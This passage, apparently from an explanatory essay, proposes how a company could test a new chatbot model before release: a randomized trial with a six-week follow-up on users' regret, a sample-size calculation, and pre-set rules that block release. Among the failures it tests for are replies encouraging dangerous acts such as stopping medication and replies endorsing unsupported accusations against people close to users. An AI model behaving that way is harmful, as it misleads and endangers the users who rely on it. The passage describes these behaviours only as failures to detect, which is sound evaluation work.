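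If the model passes, the company could randomly give consenting adults either the new version or the current one. Six weeks later, it would ask them whether they had acted on a conversation about someone close to them, whether they regretted it, and whether they were still in touch with that person. If 5% of people using the current version had regrets, the company would need about 8,100 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6%. It should also compare how many people in each group didn't answer, since those who fared worst may be the hardest to reach.

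The company should decide what would stop the release before it sees any results. It could use these rules:

- It doesn't release the model if clinicians confirm that any reply in the standard conversations encouraged something dangerous, such as stopping medication suddenly. Developers should fix failures from a worst-case search too, but a determined search will nearly always find one, so a single such failure can't be the rule for release.
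- It doesn't release the model if any group of users gets clearly more endorsements of unsupported accusations than with the current version, even if the average improves.
- It withdraws the new version if the follow-up finds clearly more regret or more broken relationships, even if users rate it higher.
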